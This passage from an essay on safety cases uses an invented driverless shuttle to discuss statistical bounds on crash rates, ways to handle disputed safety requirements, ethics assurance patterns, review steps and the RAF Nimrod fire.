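Graydon and Holloway accept that these may be extreme cases and that the techniques may work well on ordinary arguments, but they want experiments or historical studies to show it. They also reject the idea that a doubtful number is better than none, because its apparent precision may lead people to trust it too much.

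Bloomfield and Rushby answer that these counterexamples don't apply to their method because it calculates nothing until reviewers have judged the argument sound. A branch with evidence that its hazard remains would fail at that stage, before it could be averaged with 20 good ones. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the side-claim about completeness, so if that confidence fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety would fall from 89.9% to less than 0.1%. They consider the example about counting hazards contrived, since arguments usually divide in natural places.

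The first two replies are good, but they rely mostly on judgement made before the arithmetic. The method can still dilute the weakness of a branch that reviewers have accepted. If 19 equally weighted branches have 95% confidence and one has 60%, the average is 93%. The reply about counting is weaker, but the method offers a better one, because it weights each branch by its share of the risk. Splitting a hazard into ten parts therefore leaves its total weight unchanged.

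People who disagree about the requirements may also disagree about the weights. Suppose reviewers have 95% confidence in the shuttle's branch on passengers and 80% in its branch on pedestrians. With equal weights, overall confidence is 87.5%. The pedestrians' association, which set no limit for passengers, would put all the weight on the pedestrian branch and get 80%. Both calculations are correct, so readers who see only a single figure for the whole case may not be able to tell whose priorities determined the weights.

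Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use, because the results are always very low for a large argument tree. They sensibly treat their new figures mainly as a way to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on precise risk figures that left out engineers' serious concerns.

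### Three crashes in eight million kilometres

When a claim is about a rate, engineers can state the number in the claim and support it with data. Suppose the company's shuttles have driven 8 million kilometres and had three injury crashes. The best single estimate is 3/8, or 0.375 crashes per million kilometres. But with so few crashes, a more dangerous shuttle could have produced the same record by luck.

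The Poisson distribution describes how many events to expect when they happen independently at a constant average rate. If *m* is the expected number of crashes over the whole distance, the probability of seeing three or fewer is

```
e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6)
```

This probability shrinks as *m* grows and reaches 5% at *m* = 7.75. Dividing 7.75 by 8 gives the one-sided 95% upper bound, 0.97 crashes per million kilometres. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a record this good would be below 5%. The bound is more than two and a half times the estimate.

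The same calculation works for other small numbers of events:

| Events observed | Upper bound on the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 6.30 |
| 3 | 7.75 |

The first row gives a rule of thumb that if nothing has happened in *n* million kilometres, the upper bound is about 3/*n* per million kilometres. The rule also works for repeated tests. To support the claim that the shuttle fails to stop for no more than one in 10,000 dummies, the company needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 if one run fails.

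The rule also shows how little a small AI test can establish. In the leak test described earlier, Claude Opus 4 leaked nothing in 110 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the leak rate would be about 2.7% per run, which is high for a model that handles millions of conversations. That bound is too low, because the test had only 11 scenarios and ten runs of the same scenario are not independent.

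The chance that the shuttle's rate is below 0.97 depends on the record and on what people believed before they saw it. A 95% bound therefore does not by itself mean that this chance is 95%. It is 95% for someone who initially considered every possible rate equally likely, but few people would.

### What the bound assumes

The 0.97 is based on the assumptions that the company counted every injury crash, that crashes happen independently, and that the company did not use the results to decide when to stop counting. The second assumption could fail if, for example, a storm disabled several shuttles in one afternoon. The most important assumption is that the system and its setting stayed the same throughout the count and will stay the same during the period the claim covers.

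The setting can change even if the shuttle doesn't. If most of the 8 million kilometres were on wide suburban roads, the record is weak evidence of how the shuttle would perform on a narrow street outside a school. The company can still use those kilometres as evidence, but it needs a side-claim that the two settings are similar enough.

Software updates are a more regular problem. Suppose the company updated the driving software after 5 million kilometres, and all three crashes happened before the update. The new version has driven 3 million kilometres without a crash, which gives an upper bound of 1.0, so its record supports a slightly weaker claim than the full record with three crashes did. The company might want to argue that the update fixed the cause of the crashes, and so drop them but still count all 8 million kilometres. That would lower the bound to 0.37, but the new version didn't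 drive the first 5 million of those kilometres.

Frequent updates make this much worse. A fleet that drives 2 million kilometres a year and gets new software every month covers about 170,000 kilometres with each version. Even with no crashes, the upper bound on one version's crash rate is about 18 per million kilometres, which is too high to show that the version meets any of the limits under discussion.

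To use the older kilometres as evidence, the company has to argue that each monthly update left the crash rate no higher than before. Each of these side-claims will rest mostly on simulations and track tests, so the company is again using tests with dummies to support a claim about people.

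## Arguing for safety while the requirement stays disputed

The shuttle's three injury crashes in 8 million kilometres hurt people inside vehicles, and it has not injured a pedestrian. Suppose the operator, the regulator and the pedestrians' association all accept this record. They also agree to compare their limits with the 95% upper bound, roughly the highest rate that the record leaves plausible. They still reach different verdicts:

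| Party | Limit per million km | Upper bound | Verdict | Total distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1.0 injury crashes | 0.97 | Met | The existing 8 million km |
| Regulator | 0.5 injury crashes | 0.97 | Undecided | About 90 million km at the same crash rate |
| Pedestrians' association | 0.1 pedestrian injuries | 0.37 | Undecided | About 30 million km without a pedestrian injury |

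"Undecided" means that the record doesn't show whether the shuttle meets the limit. For the regulator, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.97, a range that includes the limit of 0.5.

More driving would eventually settle both open verdicts, but a fleet that covers 2 million kilometres a year would need another 41 years to satisfy the regulator and 11 to satisfy the association. At the present crash rate, the extra driving for the regulator would involve about 31 more injury crashes. The company would also have to run the service for decades before it had the evidence to justify allowing it. A shuttle could easily fail the association's test even if its true rate were 0.05 pedestrian injuries per million kilometres, half the limit, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 30 million kilometres without a pedestrian injury.

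The city therefore has to decide while the parties still disagree about the requirement. It can do this in several ways, which suit different disputes.

### Letting an authority fix the requirement

The simplest procedure is for a body with legal power to consult the parties, choose a definition and publish it. The company then copies that definition into the context box for "acceptably safe". Britain is doing this for automated vehicles with its Statement of Safety Principles.

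An authority can also make a vague phrase easier to check. The British consultation *Automated vehicles* reports that, for automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the "careful and competent driver" as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Engineers can find such people and watch them drive.

The British department chose the lowest standard the law permits because it wanted to match the UN rules and because industry respondents said that nobody had defined a higher standard that a test could measure. But research by DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. The minister had to decide how to weigh these considerations, since more crash data would not have settled the question.

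The choice will carry more weight if the people it affects took part. The department's summary of an earlier call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles*, reports 80 responses. The 65 organisations that responded included nine insurers, seven developers or manufacturers, and eleven safety and road user groups, but no disability group or local representative group. Some respondents wanted more democratic scrutiny, and others objected to relying on safety cases that manufacturers supply. The industry body ITS UK supported the later draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

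This approach works best for disputes about a threshold or the meaning of a word, and works badly when the parties don't accept the authority. In Britain, some automated passenger services need local consent as well as national approval. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) has a section on who decides whether such vehicles may use the city's roads, and its criteria for consent cover congestion, accessibility and passenger safeguarding as well as road danger. A vehicle that satisfied the minister on safety might therefore still face objections in London.

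An authority also has to say what happens when the evidence is incomplete. If the city adopted the regulator's limit of 0.5 now, the verdict on the shuttle would be "undecided", and the company still wouldn't know whether it could start.

### Meeting the strictest version

A company can sometimes avoid the argument by designing to the strictest limit that any party sets for each outcome. Carmakers in the United States have often done this by building cars to California's exhaust limits and selling them in other states too. One design was cheaper than two, and a car that met California's limit for a pollutant also met any looser limit for it.

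The strictest version of the shuttle's requirement allows at most 0.5 injury crashes and at most 0.1 pedestrian injuries per million kilometres. The company can't meet this by making the shuttle brake harder, since that protects pedestrians but puts passengers at greater risk. It would need a change that protects both groups, such as sensors that detect people earlier and so allow gentler braking.

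Meeting the strictest version of the requirement works well when that version is easy to meet. Keeping the shuttle off the school street for half an hour a day may take less effort than a year of meetings with the parents. The approach fails when the demands conflict, as the timetable and the stopping distance do on a wet road. It can also give one party a veto, because anyone who names a lower number changes the requirement for everyone. Somebody also has to pay for the extra safety, and if higher fares push passengers back into cars, the town may end up with more injuries.

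### Parallel arguments over shared evidence

The company could instead write a separate argument for each party's criterion. All the arguments would use the same test reports, hazard log and driving record, but each would have its own top-level claim and verdict. The table above is a very short version of such a case.

Loba and colleagues build something like this into their structure for automated lorries. Their main argument about the vehicle is that it satisfies "stakeholder-dependent risk acceptance criteria", limits that can differ between the people concerned. Some criteria are global, such as a crash rate over all driving. Others are scenario-based and limit the risk in a particular situation. The association's limit is global, whereas parents may care mostly about a child running out of the school gate. The company has to define each criterion in line with the relevant party's expectations,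 then show that the vehicle meets it and keeps meeting it in service.

The criteria can also cover harm to mobility, so a passengers' group could add a fourth, for example that at most one trip in 50 arrives more than five minutes late. All four arguments would have to be about the same shuttle with the same settings. Otherwise the company could use slow settings in its argument to the association and faster ones in its argument to the passengers.

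Loba and colleagues also suggest a "core" assurance case from which a company derives views for different audiences, though they leave this for future research. A core case would save a lot of duplicated work, but a company could show each audience only the view that suits it, so every view should probably include the conclusions reached in all the others.

Shared evidence may also be less neutral than it seems. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that initial risk estimates are not entirely objective in practice, because the engineers who make them differ in experience and knowledge of the system. If the company's engineers underestimated how badly a slow collision injures an elderly pedestrian, the mistake would affect every argument that used their estimate.

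Parallel arguments are most useful when the parties count different harms, because nobody has to combine the harms into one figure. But the city still has to decide whether one "met" and two "undecided" verdicts are enough. Counting verdicts would be a poor way to decide, since the result would depend on how many parties had submitted a criterion.

### Tying the claim to a named standard

A more modest claim might read: "The shuttle has at most 1.0 injury crashes per million kilometres, which is acceptably safe by the operator's criterion. The regulator and the pedestrians' association do not accept this criterion." All three parties could agree that this claim is true.

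Financial auditors similarly name the accounting framework they applied when they give an opinion on a company's accounts, and a reader who dislikes the framework can still rely on the opinion. The insulin pump safety case described earlier ties "adequately safe" to an outside guidance document.

The claim "if this criterion is right, the shuttle is safe" is conditional. Even with the driving record, readers can conclude that the shuttle is safe only if they also accept the criterion. In practice, readers drop the condition. By the time the claim reaches a press release or a council vote, it may well have become "safety case shows shuttle is safe".

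Stating the condition also doesn't justify the choice of standard, a criticism Kaas and colleagues made of the fairness measures for COMPAS. A safety case that makes a conditional claim should therefore explain why it uses that standard and report the results under the main alternatives. Conditional claims are suitable when a later decision-maker will choose the standard. For example, a supplier could make one about a camera that several transport companies will use under different rules.

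### Narrowing the use

People who disagree about running a shuttle on every street may agree about running it on some. The company starts with the full route and removes the conditions that somebody objects to until no objection remains. The shuttle could avoid the school street in the afternoon, stay in the depot on wet days or drive at 15 km/h. At that speed, it needs about 5 metres to stop on a wet road, instead of 9 metres at its highest permitted speed in the wet, but the 6 km route would take 24 minutes instead of 15.

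Dora is an AI voice agent that phones patients for clinical follow-up, for example after cataract operations. Patients who cannot speak English or who have cognitive impairments may be unsuitable for its calls and would then need another kind of follow-up. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) regards this as a disadvantage for them, but also finds that they may benefit from the staff time Dora saves. In one cataract service, the average time to follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four after Dora was introduced.

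A narrower claim can have weaker support even though it describes a safer service. Suppose the shuttle drove only 2 million of its 8 million kilometres on the streets that remain, and all three crashes happened elsewhere. The upper bound for the remaining streets is then 1.5 injury crashes per million kilometres, which exceeds even the operator's limit.

Narrowing is a particularly good response to disputes over the burden of proof, because a small service exposes few people to risk while the company collects evidence. Some respondents to the British call for evidence proposed a related approach, in which assessors would check before deployment whether the developer had followed good engineering practice, then compare the vehicles with human drivers once there was enough data. The parties should agree in advance on what would justify expanding the service, because otherwise a small trial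 can gradually become a citywide network that nobody approved.

### Negotiating a package

The software engineer Barry Boehm developed a method for negotiating requirements in the late 1980s and 1990s. In his WinWin approach, each party enters its "win conditions", the results it needs to consider the project a success. When two conditions conflict, the participants record an issue, propose options, and turn an acceptable one into an agreement. The negotiation is complete when agreements cover all the win conditions and no issue is open. In the 1990s, student teams at the University of Southern California used the method to settle requirements for multimedia library systems with the librarians who would use them.

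The shuttle's timetable in the rain is an obvious issue. The operator wants to start this year, the city wants a 15-minute trip, the association wants proof that its limit is met before the service starts, and the parents want the school street kept clear of the shuttle when children leave. One package would allow 17 minutes on wet days, keep the shuttle off the school street from 3.00 to 3.30, and let the service start now on condition that it stops for an outside review after any pedestrian injury.

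The last term gives the association some protection without requiring 30 million kilometres of evidence. A shuttle that drove 2 million kilometres a year and injured one pedestrian per million kilometres would reach its first review after about six months on average. At the association's limit of 0.1 injuries per million kilometres, it would take about five years.

Packages work because people differ in how much they care about each issue. The parents may not mind a late shuttle, and the operator may care more about a firm starting date than about half an hour on one street. Nolte and colleagues similarly argue that the public accepts certain risks if it sees enough benefit.

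Negotiation is less suitable when a party regards its demand as a right. A wheelchair user shouldn't have to give something up in return for a camera that recognises her. Unequal power is a problem too, since the operator can pay a lawyer to attend every meeting and the parents can't. The participants may also agree on something that leaves somebody absent worse off, such as moving the shuttle from the school street to the street outside a care home.

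### Leaving the disagreement on record

Engineers can sometimes continue before the parties agree on the requirements. In the 1990s, Bashar Nuseibeh, Steve Easterbrook, Anthony Finkelstein and their colleagues developed methods for working with requirements that contradict each other. They kept each party's description in a separate "viewpoint", with its own notation and history, and wrote rules for how the viewpoints should fit together. Because the descriptions stayed separate, engineers could still reason about everything else when two of them contradicted each other. When a check found a conflict, the team could resolve it, leave it for later, work around it or reduce it.

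Suppose the city requires a shuttle at every stop every 20 minutes, including the stop on the school street, while the parents require an empty street from 3.00 to 3.30. The engineers can record both demands, mark the conflict and continue work on the brakes, which the conflict doesn't affect. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook drew on studies of NASA software projects, where teams sometimes never fixed a known inconsistency because it wasn't worth fixing. They warned that a team that leaves an inconsistency in place has to keep reassessing its risk.

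The method only postpones a choice. On the first day of service, the shuttle will either drive down the school street at ten past three or stay away. If the city sends it down the street, the parents' requirement should stay in the safety case as an unresolved objection, so later reviewers know that somebody predicted a problem there.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The parties might find it easier to agree on safety measures than on a numerical limit on risk. The British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) lets them discuss what more the company could do instead of how much risk is acceptable.

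The principle comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed underground. The Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". An employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The test is deliberately weighted towards safety, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject any measure whose burden slightly exceeded its benefit.

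Suppose the shuttle fleet has 0.75 injury crashes a year and a second set of sensors would halve that. If the company values preventing one injury crash at £100,000, the sensors are worth £37,500 a year. The company should probably fit them if they cost £60,000 a year, or 1.6 times the benefit, but can probably refuse if they cost £750,000, or 20 times the benefit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets no fixed ratio, though its guidance mentions factors from 2 for low risks to the public to 10 for high ones.

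The requirement to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) normally applies only between two limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK Health and Safety Executive suggested that an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 is intolerable for a member of the public, however expensive it is to reduce. Below about one in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable and regulators do not usually ask for further measures. Between these limits, the operator has to show that the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, often by showing that it follows established good practice.

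The operator and the association could therefore both support the sensors while disagreeing about the limit, which makes ALARP useful for threshold disputes. But people can also dispute the value of a prevented injury and the ratio that counts as "gross", and the company usually knows more about its costs than anyone checking them. Good practice gives little guidance for a technology only a few years old. ALARP is also less helpful when a measure moves harm from one group to another, as harder braking does, because comparing cost with benefit provides no rule for trading a passenger's injury against a pedestrian's.

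### An argument about the ethics of the decision

All these responses leave the fairness of the decision outside the safety argument, or deal with it only through bargaining. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) makes that fairness the subject of the argument. The top-level claim in its pattern, PRAISE, is that using the system for its intended purpose and in its intended setting is ethically acceptable, which the paper defines as a decision to deploy that affected people "could not reasonably reject". Habli and colleagues later put a similar ethics argument at the top of their BIG structure.

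The pattern starts with three tables, which cover benefits, residual risks and limits on people's autonomy. The benefits need evidence because "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits", a phrase Porter and colleagues take from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The risks include anxiety, loss of privacy and loss of work as well as physical injury. The autonomy table records whether the system manipulates or deceives people, whether it responds to features of the world that they consider relevant, whether they gave informed consent, and whether they can physically stop it.

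Here is a short version for the invented shuttle:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Control over their exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Cheaper and more frequent trips | Falls when the shuttle brakes hard | They can decide not to board |
| Pedestrians on the route | Perhaps calmer traffic | Collisions | They cannot easily avoid the street |
| Families at the school | Little, if the children walk | Collisions at the gate, and cameras filming children | They asked for a ban at certain hours |
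| Bus drivers | None | Loss of work | The company did not consult them |
| Company | Income | Liability and a damaged reputation | It makes the proposal |

The justice argument uses these tables in three steps. The first removes unacceptable combinations of risk and benefit. No group should bear risk without benefit, and a group with only a minimal benefit should receive more benefit or some compensation. The bus drivers' combination is unacceptable, so the company would have to offer retraining, other jobs or payment. If it can't remove such a combination, Porter and colleagues provisionally assume that it should not deploy the system. The second step checks whether the system entrenches existing inequalities, for instance because wheelchair users can't board.

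In the third step, a mixed team and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, discuss what remains. The procedure is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium". Participants move back and forth between their judgements about particular worries, their ethical principles and the technical, legal and financial facts, revising the plan as they go. They finish when everybody can endorse the result without "unpalatable compromises". For an imagined robo-taxi service, Porter and colleagues suggest that agreement might depend on the council publishing air-quality data and reconsidering the service if air quality fell below an agreed threshold.

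The tables are valuable even if the discussion fails, because they record groups that a hazard log leaves out. For example, a team that applied the pattern to Dora, the voice agent, in four workshops found that the developer had managed many risks to patients well, but that nobody had examined the risks to clinicians as thoroughly. If Dora takes the routine calls, clinicians may see only difficult cases and burn out sooner. Trainees may lose practice, and it is unclear who is liable when a clinician follows a wrong recommendation or ignores a right one. Clinicians also have little chance to consent, since their employer decides whether to use the system.

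Those results are interim. The participants were the authors themselves, who planned further workshops with a wider range of people. So far, the study shows that the pattern can bring up neglected concerns, but not that people with opposed interests can use it to reach agreement.

Much of the argument depends on the word "reasonably". Porter and colleagues say that an objection alone does not make a decision unacceptable, since anyone can object to anything. They want participants to look for a result that others with the same aim could not reject, and they recommend an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on that aim. But a bus driver who rejects the shuttle because she would have to leave a job she likes may think her objection is reasonable, while the ethicist may not, and the pattern can't settle their disagreement by definition.

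Consent raises a similar problem. A city can't ask every pedestrian, so Porter and colleagues accept consent from trusted regulators on people's behalf. That helps only if people trust the regulator, and in a dispute over authority they don't. There is also no agreed way to measure many of the entries in the tables, or to decide which affected groups to list. The list could include the workers who label training images, or the people who will live in the city in 30 years.

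### Fairness in a tool for diabetes patients

Kaas and colleagues apply a related method, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, to the narrower claim that a system is fair. Their example system predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The method, which comes with an open-source tool, divides the claim among the stages of the system's life, from planning through development to use and withdrawal. At each stage, the developer has to justify choices that would otherwise be recorded only in the code.

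The example contains many such choices. The researchers who built the system began with 476,000 records of diabetes patients from Bradford in northern England and selected 42,000. They used the 20 measurements that appeared most often in the records, and filled gaps with the average from other patients. They chose learning algorithms common in diabetes research and used a statistics package's default performance measures.

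Kaas and colleagues want the assurance case to defend the use of popular algorithms and default measures, though they don't think these are unfair in themselves. For example, suppose a system replaces missing values with the average, which is 30 for body mass index. It would treat a patient whose unrecorded index is 40 as a much lighter person and might underestimate her risk. If one group visits doctors less often and so has more gaps in its records, the system could make this mistake more often for that group. A reviewer who saw only the overall accuracy would probably not notice.

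The fairness claim also covers clinicians. If they have to check the system's performance as well as treat patients, somebody should explain why that burden is fair and whether they get time for it. Evidence can include error rates and records of who took part in the design, though participation records have the usual weakness of process records.

The method does not remove the mathematical conflict between fairness measures when groups have different base rates, so a developer still has to choose between them. Kaas and colleagues' map of considerations makes that choice somebody's explicit responsibility, but it does not rank the measures. The map is a proof of concept, and their example mainly shows which justifications a fairness case should contain.

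### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1995 that people with different moral theories can often agree on particular decisions. He called this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized". Judges, for example, may agree on the result of a case and on a modest reason for it while disagreeing about the deeper purpose of the law.

The shuttle's parties might all accept a limit of 15 km/h past the school, each for a different reason. The parents want to protect children, the operator wants to avoid lawsuits, and the regulator thinks a careful driver would slow down there. If the slow stretch is 300 metres long, slowing from 24 km/h adds only 27 seconds to the trip. The parties could agree on this limit without agreeing on what "safe" means. A safety case could therefore mark the sub-claims that everybody accepts, even while its top-level claim stays in dispute.

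Such agreements don't extend easily to new cases. When the company proposes a street with a care home, the operator may worry less about a lawsuit and the parents may not come to the meeting. People can also agree on an abstract phrase but disagree about how to apply it, as they seem to with the "careful and competent driver". A city that relies on piecemeal agreements may therefore treat similar streets differently without being able to explain why.

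### Reasons that everyone could accept

Rawls wanted people to share reasons as well as agree on results. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that free people who reason carefully will keep disagreeing about religion and the good life, because evidence is complicated and experience differs. When the state uses its power over fundamental matters, it should therefore rely on reasons that citizens with different outlooks could reasonably be expected to accept. These include "the shuttle protects people's lives and lets disabled people travel" but not "God dislikes machines that move by themselves".

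Rawls had constitutions and basic justice in mind, not a shuttle's speed limit. But his idea still explains why a company should not defend its limit only by pointing to its profits, which the people at risk have no reason to care about.

Joseph Raz objected that acceptability is the wrong aim. He argued that the reason to act on a claim about justice is that it is true, and that wide acceptance does not make up for its being false. Jeremy Waldron objected that people disagree about justice as deeply as they disagree about religion, so a search for shared principles of justice can't avoid the disagreement. Waldron's objection seems more damaging in the shuttle case, because the association and the operator both appeal to protecting people, a reason anyone can accept, and still want different limits.

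PRAISE draws on a related view by T. M. Scanlon, in which an individual can object to a principle because of what it would do to someone in her position. On this view, a company cannot justify a serious harm to one pedestrian by adding up small benefits for many passengers. But the strength of her objection depends on whether it is judged before or after an injury. Suppose the shuttle injures 0.1 pedestrians per million kilometres, drives 2 million kilometres a year and shares its streets with 10,000 regular pedestrians. In advance, each of them has a one in 50,000 chance of injury per year, which gives them only weak grounds to object to a useful service. But somebody will be hurt about every five years, and that person will then have a strong objection. Judging by the harm afterwards would rule out nearly all traffic, including buses. Judging by the chance in advance seems more workable,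 but only if the risk is spread out. If nearly all the shuttle's victims were wheelchair users, the service would not be justified on this basis, because they could see in advance that their risk was much higher.

### Fair procedures and correct outcomes

If people can't agree on reasons, they may still agree on a way to decide. Rawls contrasted a criminal trial, where the procedure is a fallible way to find the correct outcome, with a fair bet, where no outcome is correct in advance and any result of a fair game is fair.

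Nobody can point to a fact that makes a crash-rate limit of 0.5 or 0.4 the correct one, so a fair vote after an honest discussion may be as good a justification for the choice as anyone can give. Whether the shuttle meets the chosen limit is a question of fact, because a council's vote can't change the crash rate.

The division isn't exact. A fair vote could approve a shuttle that fails to recognise wheelchair users, and many people would still call that outcome wrong. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that fairness alone can't give democratic decisions their authority, because tossing a coin is also fair. He thinks a procedure should also tend to produce better decisions than chance. This is a good reason to show the council the three verdicts and the table of affected groups before it votes.

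### Does a safety case disguise a political choice?

Some people would say that a safety case makes a political decision look like engineering. The council has to decide who may expose whom to danger, and for what benefit. The safety case turns this into crash rates and confidence bounds, which the company's experts understand but the parents don't. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Langdon Winner similarly warned that people who agree to discuss a danger as a "risk" enter a debate about probabilities and trade-offs that they are likely to lose.

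The usual reply is that an explicit argument exposes the choice. A safety case lets the association find the figure of 1.0, replace it with its own limit and see that the verdict changes, whereas without one the council might see only a demonstration and a promise. Porter and colleagues rely on this reply when they recommend assurance cases for ethical questions, since people can examine and challenge a written claim.

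Both sides describe real safety cases. The reply is convincing when outsiders can find the choices in the text, but much weaker when the choices are hidden in a training label, an averaged confidence score or a rule for what counts as passing a test, as many important ones are. Exposing these choices also helps only people who have the time and skill to read the case and the power to change something. The council could pay for an independent engineer to work for the association, and could require the company to print the verdicts under all the disputed criteria on the first page.

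### Matching responses to disputes

The responses can be combined, and most real disputes will need more than one.

| Dispute over | Suitable responses | Likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Let an authority define the word, or tie the claim to a named standard | Collecting more data before anyone has said what the word means |
| Scope of harm | Parallel arguments for each outcome, with an ethics argument to find harms nobody listed | ALARP, if it weighs only the harms already on the list |
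| Threshold | Let an accepted authority choose, meet the strictest limit if it is cheap, and use ALARP to agree on measures | A conditional claim, if readers will drop the condition |
| Distribution | An ethics or fairness argument, and negotiation that includes compensation | Meeting a stricter overall limit |
| Burden of proof | Start with a narrow use, and agree in advance on what would expand or stop it | Fixing the limit without saying what follows from incomplete evidence |
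| Authority | Negotiate who decides, give affected people a part in the decision, and keep objections on record | A ruling from the body whose authority people reject |

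## Reviewing the case and keeping it current

However the city handles the dispute, somebody has to read the shuttle's safety case and decide whether to accept it. It is better to start with the main claim, since a badly chosen one can make good tests irrelevant. Reviewers may be tempted to begin with the test reports instead, because those are the easiest part to check.

### A review in five steps

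Before opening the case, the reviewer should spend an hour writing down everything that could go wrong with a driverless shuttle in a city centre. Once people have read the company's hazard log, they find it harder to think of hazards that are not in it. The reviewer will need their own list in the last step.

1. Challenge the top-level claim. Read it together with its context boxes and restate it in plain words. If "acceptably safe" turns out to mean at most 1.0 injury crashes per million kilometres in dry weather, ask whether the council knows that this is what it would be approving.
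2. Challenge the requirements. Find out who asked for each one and who rejects it. Then look for conditions in which two of them conflict, and for something objectionable that the shuttle could do while meeting them all.
3. Challenge each side-claim. At every step, suppose that the sub-claims are true and try to describe a day on which the claim above them is false. If such a day is easy to describe, the side-claim needs more support.
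4. Challenge the evidence. Open some of the original records instead of relying on the summary. Check which software version the testers used, how many runs they discarded and why. Then go to the street and measure from how far away a person is visible.
5. Look for what is missing. Compare the hazard log with the list written at the start, and ask mechanics, bus drivers and residents what they would add. A case that mentions no failed test and no abandoned design is probably leaving something out.

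Auditors often skip the first three steps. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) quotes a former railway inspector's evidence to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. The inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Such an auditor could confirm that the shuttle company reviews its hazard log every month without noticing that the log omits battery fires.

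Adler and Klaes see a similar weakness in audits against conventional safety standards. The auditor can check every document that the standard requires, but why those documents show that the machine is safe stays implicit. Suppose a factory robot detects workers with an infrared camera, which works only if enough body heat gets through their clothes. The auditor would confirm that the engineers had used an approved technique for finding such assumptions, whereas a reviewer of an assurance case can examine the assumptions themselves and ask whether the camera would detect someone in a thick winter coat.

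### When the objection is to the requirement

The company can repeat the tests if a reviewer finds that the testers used old software, but more tests will not help if the reviewer finds that the pedestrians' association rejects the definition of "acceptably safe". When a log mixes these two kinds of objection, the company is more likely to answer the second kind with more data and mark it as closed.

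An objection to the requirement therefore needs its own kind of entry. Here is one for the invented shuttle, assuming that the company has used the operator's limit:

```
Objection 14
Aimed at:        Goal 1, definition of "acceptably safe"
Raised by:       pedestrians' association
Kind:            requirement (scope of harm, threshold)
Objection:       the definition sets no limit on
                 injuries to pedestrians
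Alternative:     at most 0.1 pedestrian injuries per million km
Verdict under
the alternative: undecided (upper bound 0.37)
Branches hit:    collisions, top speed, camera network
Who can decide:  city council
Until then:      no service on the school street
Look again:      after any pedestrian injury, or in 12 months
```

The verdict under the alternative definition is probably the most useful entry, because the council can see from it whether the dispute matters yet. If the shuttle passed under both definitions, the council could approve the service and leave the dispute for later.

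The reviewer should also give a separate opinion on the proof. For example, the reviewer might write that the evidence supports a limit of 1.0, but that this opinion does not cover whether 1.0 is the right limit. Reviewers with views about the limit should log them like anyone else, because skill in reading test data gives an engineer no special authority over how much danger pedestrians should accept.

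### The Nimrod safety case

The safety case for the RAF Nimrod failed even though everyone involved agreed that the aircraft must not catch fire.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* (2016) describes how XV230 caught fire on a surveillance mission over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Eleven minutes after the aircraft refuelled in the air, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew made their last radio contact five minutes after the first warning, and soon afterwards a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode. All 14 people on board died.

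The fire most likely started when fuel overflowed during refuelling and touched a duct carrying very hot air. Haddon-Cave gives the temperature of the pipes as 400 degrees. Engineers had put the duct there in about 1969, and later modifications added to the danger. The crew could not reach the bay where the fire started, and it had no fire suppression system.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared the safety case between 2001 and 2005. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from Haddon-Cave's October 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In the report's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because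 it had flown successfully for 30 years.

People who already believed the Nimrod was safe treated unanswered questions as unfinished paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including H73, the risk of fire at the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the work was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team later classified H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports. The aircrew and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

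Thirty years of flying did provide evidence, but much of it came from what was in effect a different aircraft. The permanent equipment for refuelling in the air dated from about 1989, and the RAF began using its Nimrods much more heavily in the late 1990s, when the aircraft were also getting old. The early years therefore provided little evidence about an ageing Nimrod that often refuelled in flight, just as experience with the shuttle's old software does not show that the new version is reliable.

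A reviewer needed no special method to discover the problem. Opening the hazard log at H73 would have been enough.

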